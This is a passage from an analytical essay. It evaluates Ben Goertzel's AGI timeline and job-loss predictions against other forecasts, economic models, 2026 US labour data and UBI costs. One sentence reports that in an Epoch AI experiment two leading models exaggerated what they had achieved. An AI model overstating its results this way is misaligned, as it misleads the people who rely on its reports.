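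Goertzel based his prediction about memory on the mistaken claim that ChatGPT had no memory of a conversation from the week before. OpenAI had let it draw on earlier chats since 2025, so part of what he predicted was already available. He also promised a "genuine cognitive architecture" that comes to understand its user over time. The memory he found flaky in June falls well short of that.

Goertzel gave evidence against his prediction about art. Five months after predicting that AI systems would make art that surprised their builders, he told Shapira that nobody was trying to solve the creativity problem. He could reply that his prediction was about less conventional methods than the ones large companies use. The prediction has no test, so nobody can hold him to either position.

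Goertzel did at least explain how reliable business analysis would work. An LLM would pass the figures to symbolic reasoning tools and would recognize the limits of its own knowledge. Epoch AI's experiment in automated research is evidence against the second part, because two leading models exaggerated what they had achieved. The experiment tested research rather than company accounts, so it isn't conclusive.

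Five of the nine predictions are too vague to score, but a little more detail would have fixed most of them. On robots, for example, he could have predicted that by December a company would sell one that could fetch a named object in an unfamiliar house nine times out of ten.

The investor Nathan Benaich publishes predictions each autumn in his *State of AI Report* and grades them a year later. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of AI forecasts, reports his latest grades as two right, five partly right and three wrong. Benaich counts a prediction with several conditions as right only if all of them came true. Under that stricter rule, Goertzel's memory prediction could be graded partly right at best.

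### Why "could arrive" has no score

AGI "could arrive within two to three years" is vague in a further way, because it has no probability attached. Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave, p, and the outcome, o:

score = (p − o)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If one person gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by April 2029 and another gives it 80%, the first scores 0.04 and the second 0.64 if it doesn't arrive, and the scores are reversed if it does. Both could truthfully say that AGI "could arrive" by then, so the phrase doesn't distinguish a good forecast from a bad one. Goertzel will seem to have been right if AGI appears in 2028, but if it doesn't,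 he can say he only called it possible.

His remarks to Shapira allow a guess at the missing probability. He called 2029 a good estimate and 2027 and 2032 plausible alternatives, so he probably gives about even odds of AGI by some time in 2029 and slightly less than even odds by April of that year. If so, an April 2029 without AGI would hardly count against him. He might reject the exercise, since he called pinning down such numbers "a fool's game" when Shapira asked him for the odds of a global catastrophe.

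Al-Sibai reports that in 2023 Shane Legg of DeepMind repeated a prediction he had made more than ten years earlier, a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Anyone can score this forecast if they can settle what counts as AGI. But a single 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so the score is little evidence of Legg's skill. Judging a forecaster requires many predictions with probabilities, and Goertzel has published almost none.

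### How other AI forecasts have fared

The best-known study of past AI predictions, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), drew on 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with human-level abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the middle of a range or the date to which the predictor gave even odds. He and Sotala then compared experts' predictions with those of non-experts, and both with predictions that had already failed.

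The experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 failed predictions showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that a date about twenty years away is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too distant to embarrass anyone if it proves wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the author's expected lifespan.

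Goertzel doesn't fit the twenty-year pattern. His forecasts have put AGI at most 13 years away, near enough for him to be publicly proved wrong. But Armstrong and Sotala's main reason for expecting experts to do badly still applies to him. People develop good judgement when they make the same kind of prediction repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. No one has had that practice with AGI, because it has not yet been achieved.

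They also distinguished grind, meaning progress through steady work and money, from insight. Project managers can often predict grind fairly well. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem. AI settled it in November 2026. Ten months earlier, Goertzel had hoped for progress on the Millennium problems, but even he did not say which problem or when. In arguing for 2029, he treats AGI mostly as grind, a matter of combining existing ideas. If the combination requires a new idea, the date could be much too early or much too late.

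At a 2006 conference on the future of AI, 41% of the researchers polled said it would take more than 50 years for computers to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen. Goertzel and colleagues cited this poll as background to their own. If AGI does arrive around 2029, Goertzel's predicted date of 2016 will have been about 13 years too early, and those researchers will have been too cautious by a much wider margin.

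Predictions about specific abilities have been more accurate than predictions about AGI. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded a survey in which researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as decoding an unknown language from a text like the Rosetta Stone. It judged that, overall, the researchers had got the pace of progress "just right". Each milestone is a single task, so an observer can usually tell whether AI has done it.

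More recently, most people have underestimated how fast AI would progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, as did Todd, whose March 2025 article had drawn accusations of hype. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Advances they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

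AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the optimists a much worse record. Only one of its five settled forecasts came true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures include a prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. But five forecasts is a tiny sample, and the site collects the most publicized predictions. It also counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd would call it slightly optimistic. A year's delay may not matter much to someone planning a career, but it is a large error in a forecast of "two to three years".

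### What other people forecast now

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and head of DeepMind, forecasts almost the same date as Goertzel. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports from a Wall Street Journal profile that in October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, or between October 2028 and October 2029. Earlier in the year he had said three to five years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity by itself. Hardly any human could do that, so the test is much stricter than his definition. Like Goertzel, he runs an organisation that is trying to build AGI, and he seems to have based his forecast on judgement, without a published calculation.

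Reports conflict on when Daniel Kokotajlo expects AGI. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the writing of "AI 2027", a widely read scenario from April 2025. In October 2026, Voss wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his date from 2027 to 2034. But Lee lists a date of 2028 from the quarterly update that Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published on 2 April 2026.

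Two differences explain most of the conflict. The revision that Voss describes dates from January, so it is older than the April update even though the article is newer. The 2028 date is also for an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a leading AI company's programmers, while Voss gives 2034 as the date for AGI in one sentence and for superintelligence in another. An automated coder in 2028 and superintelligence some years later would be consistent forecasts. Kokotajlo's date therefore supports Goertzel's forecast less than it seems to, because an AI could replace programmers and still be unable to learn most other jobs.

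Benaich's newest predictions, published on 8 October 2026, end with the words "AGI 2027". Lee objects that this prediction is the only one of the nine that lacks the definition it needs, so Benaich will have trouble grading it next autumn.

Surveys give much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters about AGI. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the person. Panel members estimated when more than half of them would agree that such a system exists, assuming this happened before 2100. The median year was 2050.

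The largest researcher survey on AI Impacts' list of such polls dates from 2023. It drew 1,714 answers from people who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal, about 15% of those invited. Taken together, they gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The 2022 survey had put the 50% date at 2060, 13 years later. The 2023 respondents answered before the reasoning models of 2024 and the proofs of 2026, and might well give earlier dates now.

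Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where members of the public make predictions and receive scores, have moved further. Shapira recalled that its users once expected AGI around 2050 and said that by June 2026 they were converging on around 2029. Metaculus has more than one question about AGI, with different standards, and he did not say which he meant.

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Date | Method |
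|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benaich | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 | Own judgement |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | AI that can replace an AI company's programmers | 2028 | Quarterly update of a published forecast |
| Goertzel | April 2026 | Human-level AGI, with no test | April 2028 to April 2029 | Kurzweil's trend and own judgement |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2028 to October 2029 | Own judgement |
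| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 | Survey with 1,714 answers |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | Better than top professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks, at limited cost | 2050 | Median of the panel |

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, says that company leaders have the best view of the next generation of AI but don't define AGI clearly. Superforecasters have proved their skill on current events, but it may not carry over to something unprecedented. Samotsvety, another group of forecasters, also has a good record, but its members are particularly interested in AI, which may make them readier to expect a lot from it.

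### How much of the spread comes from definitions

Changing a question's wording can move a forecast by decades. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Others in the same survey answered a question about occupations instead of tasks, and they gave a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, three times the gap between Benaich's date and the panel's. They should be close together, since an occupation consists of tasks.

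Whether an AI system counts as AGI also depends on the definition. GPT-6 Astra probably counts as a Competent AGI on DeepMind's 2023 scale, which requires matching the median skilled adult, so by that definition AGI had probably arrived by September 2026. The panel requires performance at the 90th percentile, and most of its members must agree that a system has reached it. Under the panel's definition, the median forecast for AGI was 24 years after September 2026.

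But people also disagree when their definitions are similar. Kanchwala recalls that in January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years. That definition is roughly as demanding as the panel's, but his forecast implies 2027 or early 2028, more than twenty years before the panel's median. Amodei thinks progress will continue at its recent speed or faster, whereas the typical panel member evidently expects something to slow it down.

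Goertzel's milestone seems closer to the demanding end, because he says it would make most jobs obsolete. His disagreement with the panel is therefore mostly about speed. Todd's results support Goertzel on this, since superforecasters and experts have both underestimated the pace of progress. But Todd's results also suggest adding time to any date from someone who is building AGI. The amount depends on how one extends the rule that a promised six months meant six to 18 months. If the delay is at most a year, Goertzel's window runs from April 2028 to April 2030. If progress can take up to three times as long as promised, the window runs to April 2035. Todd tested forecasts over 18 months, which is too short to show which reading is better.

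## Whether human-level AGI would make most jobs obsolete

Goertzel's claim about jobs holds only if human-level AGI can do the work of most jobs more cheaply than people, employers adopt it, and the economy creates too little new work for the people AGI displaces.

If AGI meets the demanding standard Goertzel seems to have in mind, it can do the work of most jobs almost by definition, though it would need robots for physical ones. Whether those jobs become obsolete also depends on what AGI costs, how widely employers adopt it and how much new work there is for people. These economic questions remain open however capable AGI is.

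### Tasks, jobs and wages

People use "automation" to mean several things, including taking over tasks and eliminating jobs, that need not happen together. Suppose a law firm employs ten paralegals who spend half their time drafting contracts, and an AI system automates the drafting. The firm now needs only five paralegals for the same amount of business, so it may eliminate five jobs. But if cheaper contracts bring in twice as many clients, it still needs all ten for the rest of the work.

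Wages can fall even if the firm keeps everyone. If other firms lay off their paralegals, those people will compete for the ten jobs, and some will accept lower pay. When Goertzel says jobs will become "obsolete", he may mean that machines could do them, that nobody will have them, or that they will no longer pay enough to live on.

### How many jobs he thinks AI could do

Goertzel thinks AI could make most jobs obsolete without AGI. In May 2023 he told the news agency AFP that the share could be "maybe 80 percent", according to The Star's *Expert* (2023). He was referring to ChatGPT-like systems that would follow in the next few years, which he expected to automate nearly every job involving paperwork. In early 2024 he told Koetsier that the share might be 80, 90 or 95%. He admitted that he used to think only AGI could affect the economy so broadly.

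In *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Goertzel said LLMs with minor additions could take over about 95% of jobs, though he called this "a big hand wavy figure". He explained the figure most fully there, arguing that most people at work repeat what others have already done and recorded on the internet, so a system that is very good at matching new cases to recorded ones can do most jobs without being inventive.

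No calculation supports the percentages, and they look too high for existing systems. Goertzel's argument ought to be strongest for office work, but GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on a test of automating office tasks in September 2026, more than three years after his interview with AFP. He could reply that the minor additions are still missing, but they don't sound minor if they would more than double a leading model's score.

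His estimate also causes a problem for his claim about AGI. If LLMs could already do most jobs and most people still have one, then AI being able to do a job is not enough to make it obsolete. Goertzel accepts this and blames habit, regulation and professional self-interest. Much of his case therefore depends on how employers would respond to AGI. He thinks it would be so much better or cheaper than people that employers could no longer put off using it.

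### Which jobs would go first

In April 2026 Goertzel told Wells that lawyers and graphic artists were becoming obsolete before plumbers, electricians and research mathematicians, according to AI Domain News. "That wasn't obvious to anyone", he said. In his opinion piece, Goertzel wrote that AI can already replace many middle managers too. He said bureaucracies had spent decades making jobs predictable, which accidentally made them easy to automate.

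This order follows from his idea that AI is best at repeating recorded work. The internet has many contracts and logos for AI to learn from, but a plumber works with different old pipes in every house, and a mathematician's job is to prove things nobody has proved before.

Plumbers also benefit because the tasks that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for computers. Korinek and Suh point out in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) that a basic computer needs only one operation to add two numbers, while the human brain may use the equivalent of billions. Seeing, or walking over uneven ground, feels effortless to people but takes a great deal of computing.

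Mathematicians fit the order less well. Within seven months of the interview, AI had proved the local smoothing conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. Universities still pay mathematicians to teach, supervise students and decide which questions are worth asking, so lawyers may yet lose their jobs first. But AI can now do some of the work of proving new theorems better than mathematicians can, and that was the part of the job that should have protected them.

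That weakens one of the two exceptions Goertzel has described. In ZDNET's *Future ChatGPT versions could replace a majority of work people do today*, he said AI would not replace work that requires groundbreaking creativity or jobs "where the essence is human contact", such as preschool teaching. If creativity protects fewer people's jobs than he thought, more people will need jobs based on human contact.

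### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage gives economists a standard reason to expect that people will still have work even if machines are better at everything. It depends on how much of one thing a worker or machine gives up to produce another. Susskind's *What will remain for people to do* applies this reasoning to AGI.

Suppose that in one day a unit of computing can produce either 10 units of care or 100 units of software, while a worker can produce either 5 units of care or 1 unit of software. Computing is better at both, but using it to produce one unit of care means producing 10 fewer units of software, compared with only 0.2 fewer for the worker. As long as computing is scarce, it makes sense to use it for software and leave care to people.

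The same numbers set a limit on wages. A worker produces half as much care as a unit of computing, so no employer choosing on cost alone would pay the worker more than half the unit's price:

highest daily wage = (5 ÷ 10) × daily price of a unit of computing

The worker can earn up to 50 a day if the unit costs 100 a day, but at most 1 if the price falls to 2. The worker still has the comparative advantage in care, so the job can remain, but at a far lower wage.

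How much a fall in wages hurts a worker depends on what the worker buys. Care becomes cheaper along with computing. If the price of 10 units of care falls from 100 to 2, a worker whose daily wage falls from 50 to 1 can still buy five units. But rent need not fall with wages, because cheap computing does not create more land in cities. A worker who pays 20 a day in rent could manage on a wage of 50 but not on 1.

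A very low wage can also lead to unemployment. If the law sets a minimum wage of 15 a day, nobody can legally employ this worker for 1 a day. Without a minimum wage, the worker might still decide that 1 a day isn't worth the bus fare.

Goertzel expects AGI to make machines more productive very quickly, and he told Shapira that it could become 10 to 100 times more efficient just by rewriting its own software. If a unit of computing still cost 100 but produced 100 units of care instead of 10, a worker would do the work of only a twentieth of a unit, and the limit on the wage would drop from 50 to 5. With a hundredfold improvement, it would drop to 0.5. The price of computing might rise for a while as demand grew, which would support wages until factories had made enough chips.

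The economist Tyler Cowen uses comparative advantage to argue against mass unemployment. In *Human life in a post AGI world*, he says he thinks it more likely that many jobs will still need people and that everyone will have more leisure. Comparative advantage supports the first expectation, but it doesn't guarantee a decent wage, and people who can't pay the rent would enjoy their leisure much less. Susskind emphasises the risk to wages. In his earlier models, people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks and their wages fall to zero. Other economists have built models with better outcomes for workers, but he notes that these depend heavily on the economy continuing to create tasks that suit people.

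### Korinek and Suh's model

Korinek and Suh formally model the transition to AGI, which they define as AI that can perform every task a person can. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity. As technology improves, machines can do increasingly complex tasks. Production needs all kinds of tasks, so plenty of one does not fully make up for a shortage of another.

Tasks that only people can do therefore become a bottleneck. Wages are high while machines are plentiful and people are still needed to complete the work. But each advance in automation pushes workers into a smaller set of tasks, where competition among them lowers wages. Building more machines raises wages by making the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation.

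Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital per worker, and A the general level of productivity. With the values that Korinek and Suh use for their simulations, the wage w is:

w = A(1 − Φ)² ÷ [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²]²

The formula applies while K is greater than Φ ÷ (1 − Φ). Below that point, workers are no longer scarce, and the wage drops to A, which is also what a unit of capital earns. The model starts with machines able to do 60.8% of tasks, K at 4.6 and A at 0.5, which gives a wage of about 1.40. The table shows the formula's results for other cases, with the starting wage set to 100.

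| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with the starting capital | Wage with twice the capital | Wage with ten times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 146 | 209 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 | 490 |
| 95% | 36 | 36 | 182 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Wages can therefore collapse well before machines can do everything. With the starting capital, they fall to their lowest level when machines can do about 82% of tasks. With ten times as much capital, workers would earn more than they did at the start even if machines could do 95% of tasks. Once machines can do every task, no amount of capital raises wages, because people no longer do anything that machines can't.

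The last few per cent of tasks therefore matter a great deal for wages. An AI that meets OpenAI's definition of AGI by outperforming people at most economically valuable work might eventually leave them better paid, but one that can do all of it would not. Goertzel's figures of 80 and 95% refer to jobs, so they don't translate directly into the model's tasks, but they fall in the range where wages depend most on how quickly society builds machines.

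Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

- **Business as usual:** machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages keep rising.
- **AGI in 20 years:** wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before machines can do every task.
- **AGI in five years:** wages collapse after about three years.
- **A burst of automation:** AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital.

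In both AGI scenarios, wages stay low even though output eventually grows by 18% a year. The five-year scenario is close to Goertzel's forecast. If the five years start from the paper's publication in March 2024, full automation would arrive in 2029.

The model leaves out unemployment and delays in adoption, both of which matter for his claim. It assumes that everyone always works, so people in it can be poorly paid but never jobless. It also assumes that employers start using a machine as soon as it saves them money. Three years is therefore how long wages would last if adoption were immediate, which makes it a poor forecast for a real labour market.

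Korinek and Suh's basic model has a single wage for all workers. When they allow for different skills, a shrinking group of "superstar" workers can earn more and more while most people's labour loses much of its value. Scarce resources can also hold wages down. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. But automating research can raise wages along with other incomes, because it makes the whole economy more productive.

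### Work that people want other people to do

Society could keep some jobs for people even when machines can do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, wages can keep growing after full automation becomes technically possible, provided there are enough of these jobs.

Susskind explains why demand for some human work might last. People sometimes care about how something is done as well as the result. They may like knowing that a person made a piece of furniture, or enjoy watching someone do something difficult. After the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, chess became more popular than it had been for decades. A dying patient may want company from someone who can feel sympathy, which Susskind thinks machines can't do unless they become conscious. Many people also believe that a human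 should decide whether a defendant goes to prison, however good a machine's judgement is.

He doubts that any of these reasons is completely secure. Tastes change, and few people would insist on a human doctor if a machine were far more accurate. It may also be that people only wanted the result. Many shoppers who once dealt with friendly cashiers were content with a machine that took their money. The belief that a person ought to make moral decisions is more durable if it doesn't depend on results, but it may be hard to keep as machines improve.

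How many jobs remain matters as much as whether any do. Chess shows that people will watch other people compete, but a few hundred players can entertain the whole world. Care could employ more people because a nurse can look after only a few patients at once. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* argues that people could keep some jobs even after AI outperforms them at all mental and physical work. That is a reasonable objection to the idea that nobody will work, but Goertzel claims only that most jobs will disappear.

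Goertzel expects nursing and teaching jobs to last longer than most. Yet at the conference where he spoke to AFP in 2023, his group was showing a robot nurse called Grace, and he predicted that education would be "an amazing market for humanoid robots". He said Grace would not eliminate jobs, because too few people want to work in nursing. But that is true only while people have better options. If AI took 95% of jobs, there would be 20 workers for each remaining job. Many former accountants would then want to be nurses, and hospitals could pay nurses less.

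According to a short summary of his views by mendicott (2023), Goertzel thinks progress towards AGI will eliminate more jobs than it creates. This would be a break from the past, when new kinds of work always appeared. Most people once worked on farms, and in rich countries only a few per cent still do, but the farm workers' descendants found other jobs and became far richer.

Tractors could not do the office and factory jobs that later employed farmers' children, whereas a human-level AGI could learn a new job as soon as someone invented it. Korinek and Suh make the same point about prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI. It combines old tasks, such as defining a goal, writing a draft and judging the result, even though it looks like a new occupation. Goertzel told Wells that prompt engineering had been the most important skill two years earlier and no longer was. New work would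 probably have to come from jobs in which people want a human being.

### How quickly employers would adopt it

Goertzel gave the Future of Life Institute's podcast examples of employers not using AI that worked. His friends' company had automated the drive-through at some McDonald's restaurants. He said the system worked, but McDonald's withdrew it for organisational reasons and later planned another. He also described a hospital in Shanghai where, more than ten years earlier, patients in the waiting room told a chatbot their symptoms and the doctor checked its diagnosis. He blamed regulation for American hospitals not doing the same. In law, he said, firms have little reason to reorganise around AI while they can bill a client for an hour when the work took two minutes.

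These anecdotes come from someone who sells AI, and a restaurant chain may have had better reasons for dropping a system than he knew. But they fit the wider figures. CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of research by the bank Goldman Sachs, reports that about 25% of American firms were using AI in late 2026, four years after ChatGPT appeared, and that 28.2% planned to use it within six months. More than 60% of firms in computing and publishing were using it. A firm can also count as a user without having replaced any workers.

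Goertzel is inclined to think the delay will end suddenly. He borrows the idea from the writer Calum Chace, who expects human jobs to become obsolete in "one huge batch". On this view, employers will resist until AI is close to AGI, and then the savings will be too large to ignore. Goertzel told the podcast that massive job losses might be three to six years away. A sudden change is hard to reconcile with the transitional period he described to Wells. He may mean that the job losses would be sudden by historical standards but still take a few years.

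The strongest reason to expect sudden job losses is Goertzel's forecast that significantly superhuman AI will follow AGI within six to 12 months, or within one to three years according to his podcast interview. He told Shapira that improved chips would then multiply its efficiency again over another year or two, so employers would have a growing financial incentive to replace workers. AI could improve a hundredfold in the two years someone spent retraining as a teacher.

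Several obstacles would remain no matter how intelligent the machine was. A superintelligence could pass every medical exam and still lack a licence to practise. It could design a robot plumber in an afternoon, but factories would need years to build millions of them. Patients, voters and trade unions could also refuse to accept such a machine. Goertzel expects AGI to reorganise factories, which would shorten the wait for robots but would not change licensing laws.

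Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, takes the possibility of self-improving AI seriously but argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects future jobs to be radically different. Cowen compares AI with an earlier change that took 40 years, and thinks that adopting strong AI will take less time than that but more than "just a year or two".

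Slow adoption seems more likely for most jobs, at least in the first few years. Chace's idea applies best to jobs that people do entirely on a computer, where an employer can replace a worker without needing a robot or a change in the law. Those jobs could disappear quickly, while nurses, electricians and judges would keep theirs much longer.

### What the labour market showed in late 2026

U.S. employment data do not yet show mass job losses. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and payrolls fell by 6,000, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics described as "essentially unchanged", according to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026). Economists had expected 90,000 new jobs, and the government cut its job figures for September and October by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*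 (2026).

The unemployment rate can understate a loss of work because it counts only people who are looking for a job. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell by a tenth of a point because about 178,000 people left the labour force, which had shrunk by 1 million in a year. Some of them may have stopped looking after losing work to AI, but retirement or lower immigration could produce the same figures. One economist he quotes instead concluded from the weak hiring that nearly everyone who wanted a job already had one.

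The pattern of losses doesn't point to AI either. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, more than any other sector Rainey lists, and chatbots can't do physical work such as cleaning hotel rooms. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. Hourly pay had risen 3% in a year while prices rose 3.7%, so the average worker could buy slightly less, but inflation explains that more simply than AI does.

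*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, against 319,000 extra construction jobs from building data centres. The layoffs average about 5,000 a month in a labour force of roughly 170 million. In October there were only about 1,200, and CFi.CN says that companies had begun to blame the market and the economy rather than AI.

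Goldman Sachs's count of AI-linked layoffs could be too high or too low. It includes only layoffs that companies announced and blamed on AI, so it misses firms that stop replacing people who leave. It also includes cuts that companies would have made anyway but blamed on AI, perhaps because that sounds better to investors than falling sales. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) objects that the bank has not shown how it counts them. Jobs building data centres don't cancel out the layoffs, because they go to different people and many will end when the data centres are finished.

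The clearest signs of an effect are in a few occupations. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that Goldman found weak job markets in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of technology. Graphic design was one of the two fields Goertzel named in April. Wilkins is cautious about blaming AI, because there is little evidence that it makes workplaces more productive. He cites a finding that people who use AI in their jobs work 90 minutes more a day than those who don't. But busy people may be more likely to use AI, so the finding is weak evidence of how AI changes a job.

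Young workers may be finding fewer opportunities before anyone loses a job. Faisal cites an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19% below its baseline. Unemployment among young technology workers had also risen above the industry-wide rate. This is what one would expect if firms used AI for the simple work they once gave to beginners.

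A gap like this is hard to interpret because nobody can observe how many young people firms would have hired without AI. High interest rates or the end of a hiring boom could affect the same occupations at the same time. Comparing younger and older workers in one occupation helps, since a slump in demand should affect both. But firms in trouble often stop hiring before they lay anyone off, which hurts beginners most. The 19% also measures missing jobs in certain occupations, and some of the people who would have had them are probably working elsewhere.

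Older workers seem to suffer more after losing a job. In *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that workers displaced by AI take about five weeks longer to find a new job, and that those aged 35 and over are hit hardest. This gives some support to Goertzel's warning about a "lost generation" in mid-career, though a five-week delay is much less serious than the loss of a career.

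### What these figures can show about AGI

Labour statistics from 2026 are better evidence about LLMs than about AGI. Goertzel said in 2023 that AI could make 80% of jobs obsolete. The statistics don't refute that claim, but they are evidence against reading it as a prediction that those jobs would soon be gone. They also show that even if AI could make jobs obsolete, little may change for several years.

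Past automation and today's LLMs can't show what would happen if a machine could learn any job as well as a person, because both leave people with abilities that machines lack. Those abilities matter in Korinek and Suh's model, where wages can rise for decades while a few tasks remain for people, then collapse when none do. A calm labour market is compatible with that outcome and with Chace's single wave, in which few jobs disappear until nearly all do. But the calm doesn't support a theory that predicts calm until the last moment, so Goertzel needs other evidence for it.

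A recession would help test Goertzel's claim that LLMs could do almost all office work. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns, according to Goldman economist Joseph Briggs. The bank's forecast amounts to about 15 million people in the United States, though it is much lower than anything Goertzel has suggested. If firms laid off office workers in the next recession and did not rehire them when sales recovered, that would be good evidence that AI had already replaced more work than the 2026 figures show. If firms did rehire them, Goertzel's claim would be much harder to believe.

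## Universal basic income as the answer to lost wages

If AGI took over most paid work, most households would lose their main income even as the economy produced more. Goertzel expects governments in rich countries to replace the lost wages with a universal basic income, but he is much less hopeful about poor countries.

### Goertzel's case

Goertzel made his fullest argument for a UBI in a 2023 interview with Fox News. Lanum's *Super AGI and the Matrix* quotes him as saying that once 30, 50 or 70% of jobs had gone, the developed world would have no choice but to provide "free money for the people whose jobs are eliminated". He thought a UBI was "almost an inevitability", even in the United States, because a rich country would not leave half its people homeless and could not imprison that many. He repeated the prediction in a later interview with crypto.news, *SingularityNET’s Dr. Ben Goertzel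 on AGI, crypto and the end of jobs*.

Companies also have an economic reason to support a UBI. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) cites the futurist Martin Ford, who says that if jobs stop putting money in consumers' hands, something else will have to, or businesses will lose their customers. This reason is not decisive, because the owners of the machines could also sell to one another.

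Goertzel worries more about poor countries. He told Lanum that robots would take over the factory and mining jobs that rich countries now send abroad. People in poor countries would fall back on subsistence farming, which doesn't pay for medicine, electricity or a phone. Their governments might not have the money for a UBI, and rich countries have shown little willingness to give foreign aid. He told crypto.news that in a place like the Central African Republic, jobs could disappear before the benefits of the technology arrived.

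Goertzel expects superintelligence to eventually make money much less important. He imagined drones dropping a 3D printer in every backyard to make food and entertainment. A UBI would therefore be needed mainly in the years before superintelligence. He told Shapira that the biggest risk of short-term human suffering lies between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence.

In these interviews, as in the one with Wells, Goertzel does not specify the amount, the funding or the starting date. "Free money for the people whose jobs are eliminated" would not be universal, since people who kept their jobs would get nothing. He also told Lanum that Western leaders would not deal with the problem until it hit them, in which case the first people to lose their jobs would be waiting for a programme that nobody had designed. The pandemic offers some reassurance, since in 2020 the US government began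 sending adults up to $1,200 each within three weeks of passing the law that authorised the payments. A permanent income would be much harder to arrange than that one-off payment, which was funded by borrowing.

### What it would cost in the United States

Discussions of a UBI often use $1,000 a month as an example. For every American adult, that comes to:

$1,000 × 12 months × 270 million adults = $3.24 trillion a year

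The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, so the payments would take 62% of its revenue before it spent anything on pensions, health care or defence. The government is also poorly placed to borrow the money. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites official projections that federal debt will grow from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in three decades, even without a UBI.

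The gross cost overstates the burden, because someone who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax is no better or worse off. A negative income tax avoids this circular flow by paying only people with low earnings:

payment = $12,000 − 40% × earnings

With these example numbers, a person with no earnings gets $12,000, a person who earns $10,000 gets $8,000, and payments stop once earnings reach $30,000. If 20% of adults earned nothing and everyone else earned more than $30,000, the scheme would cost $648 billion, a fifth as much as the UBI. But if 80% earned nothing, it would cost $2.6 trillion, so most of the saving would disappear in the future that Goertzel predicts.

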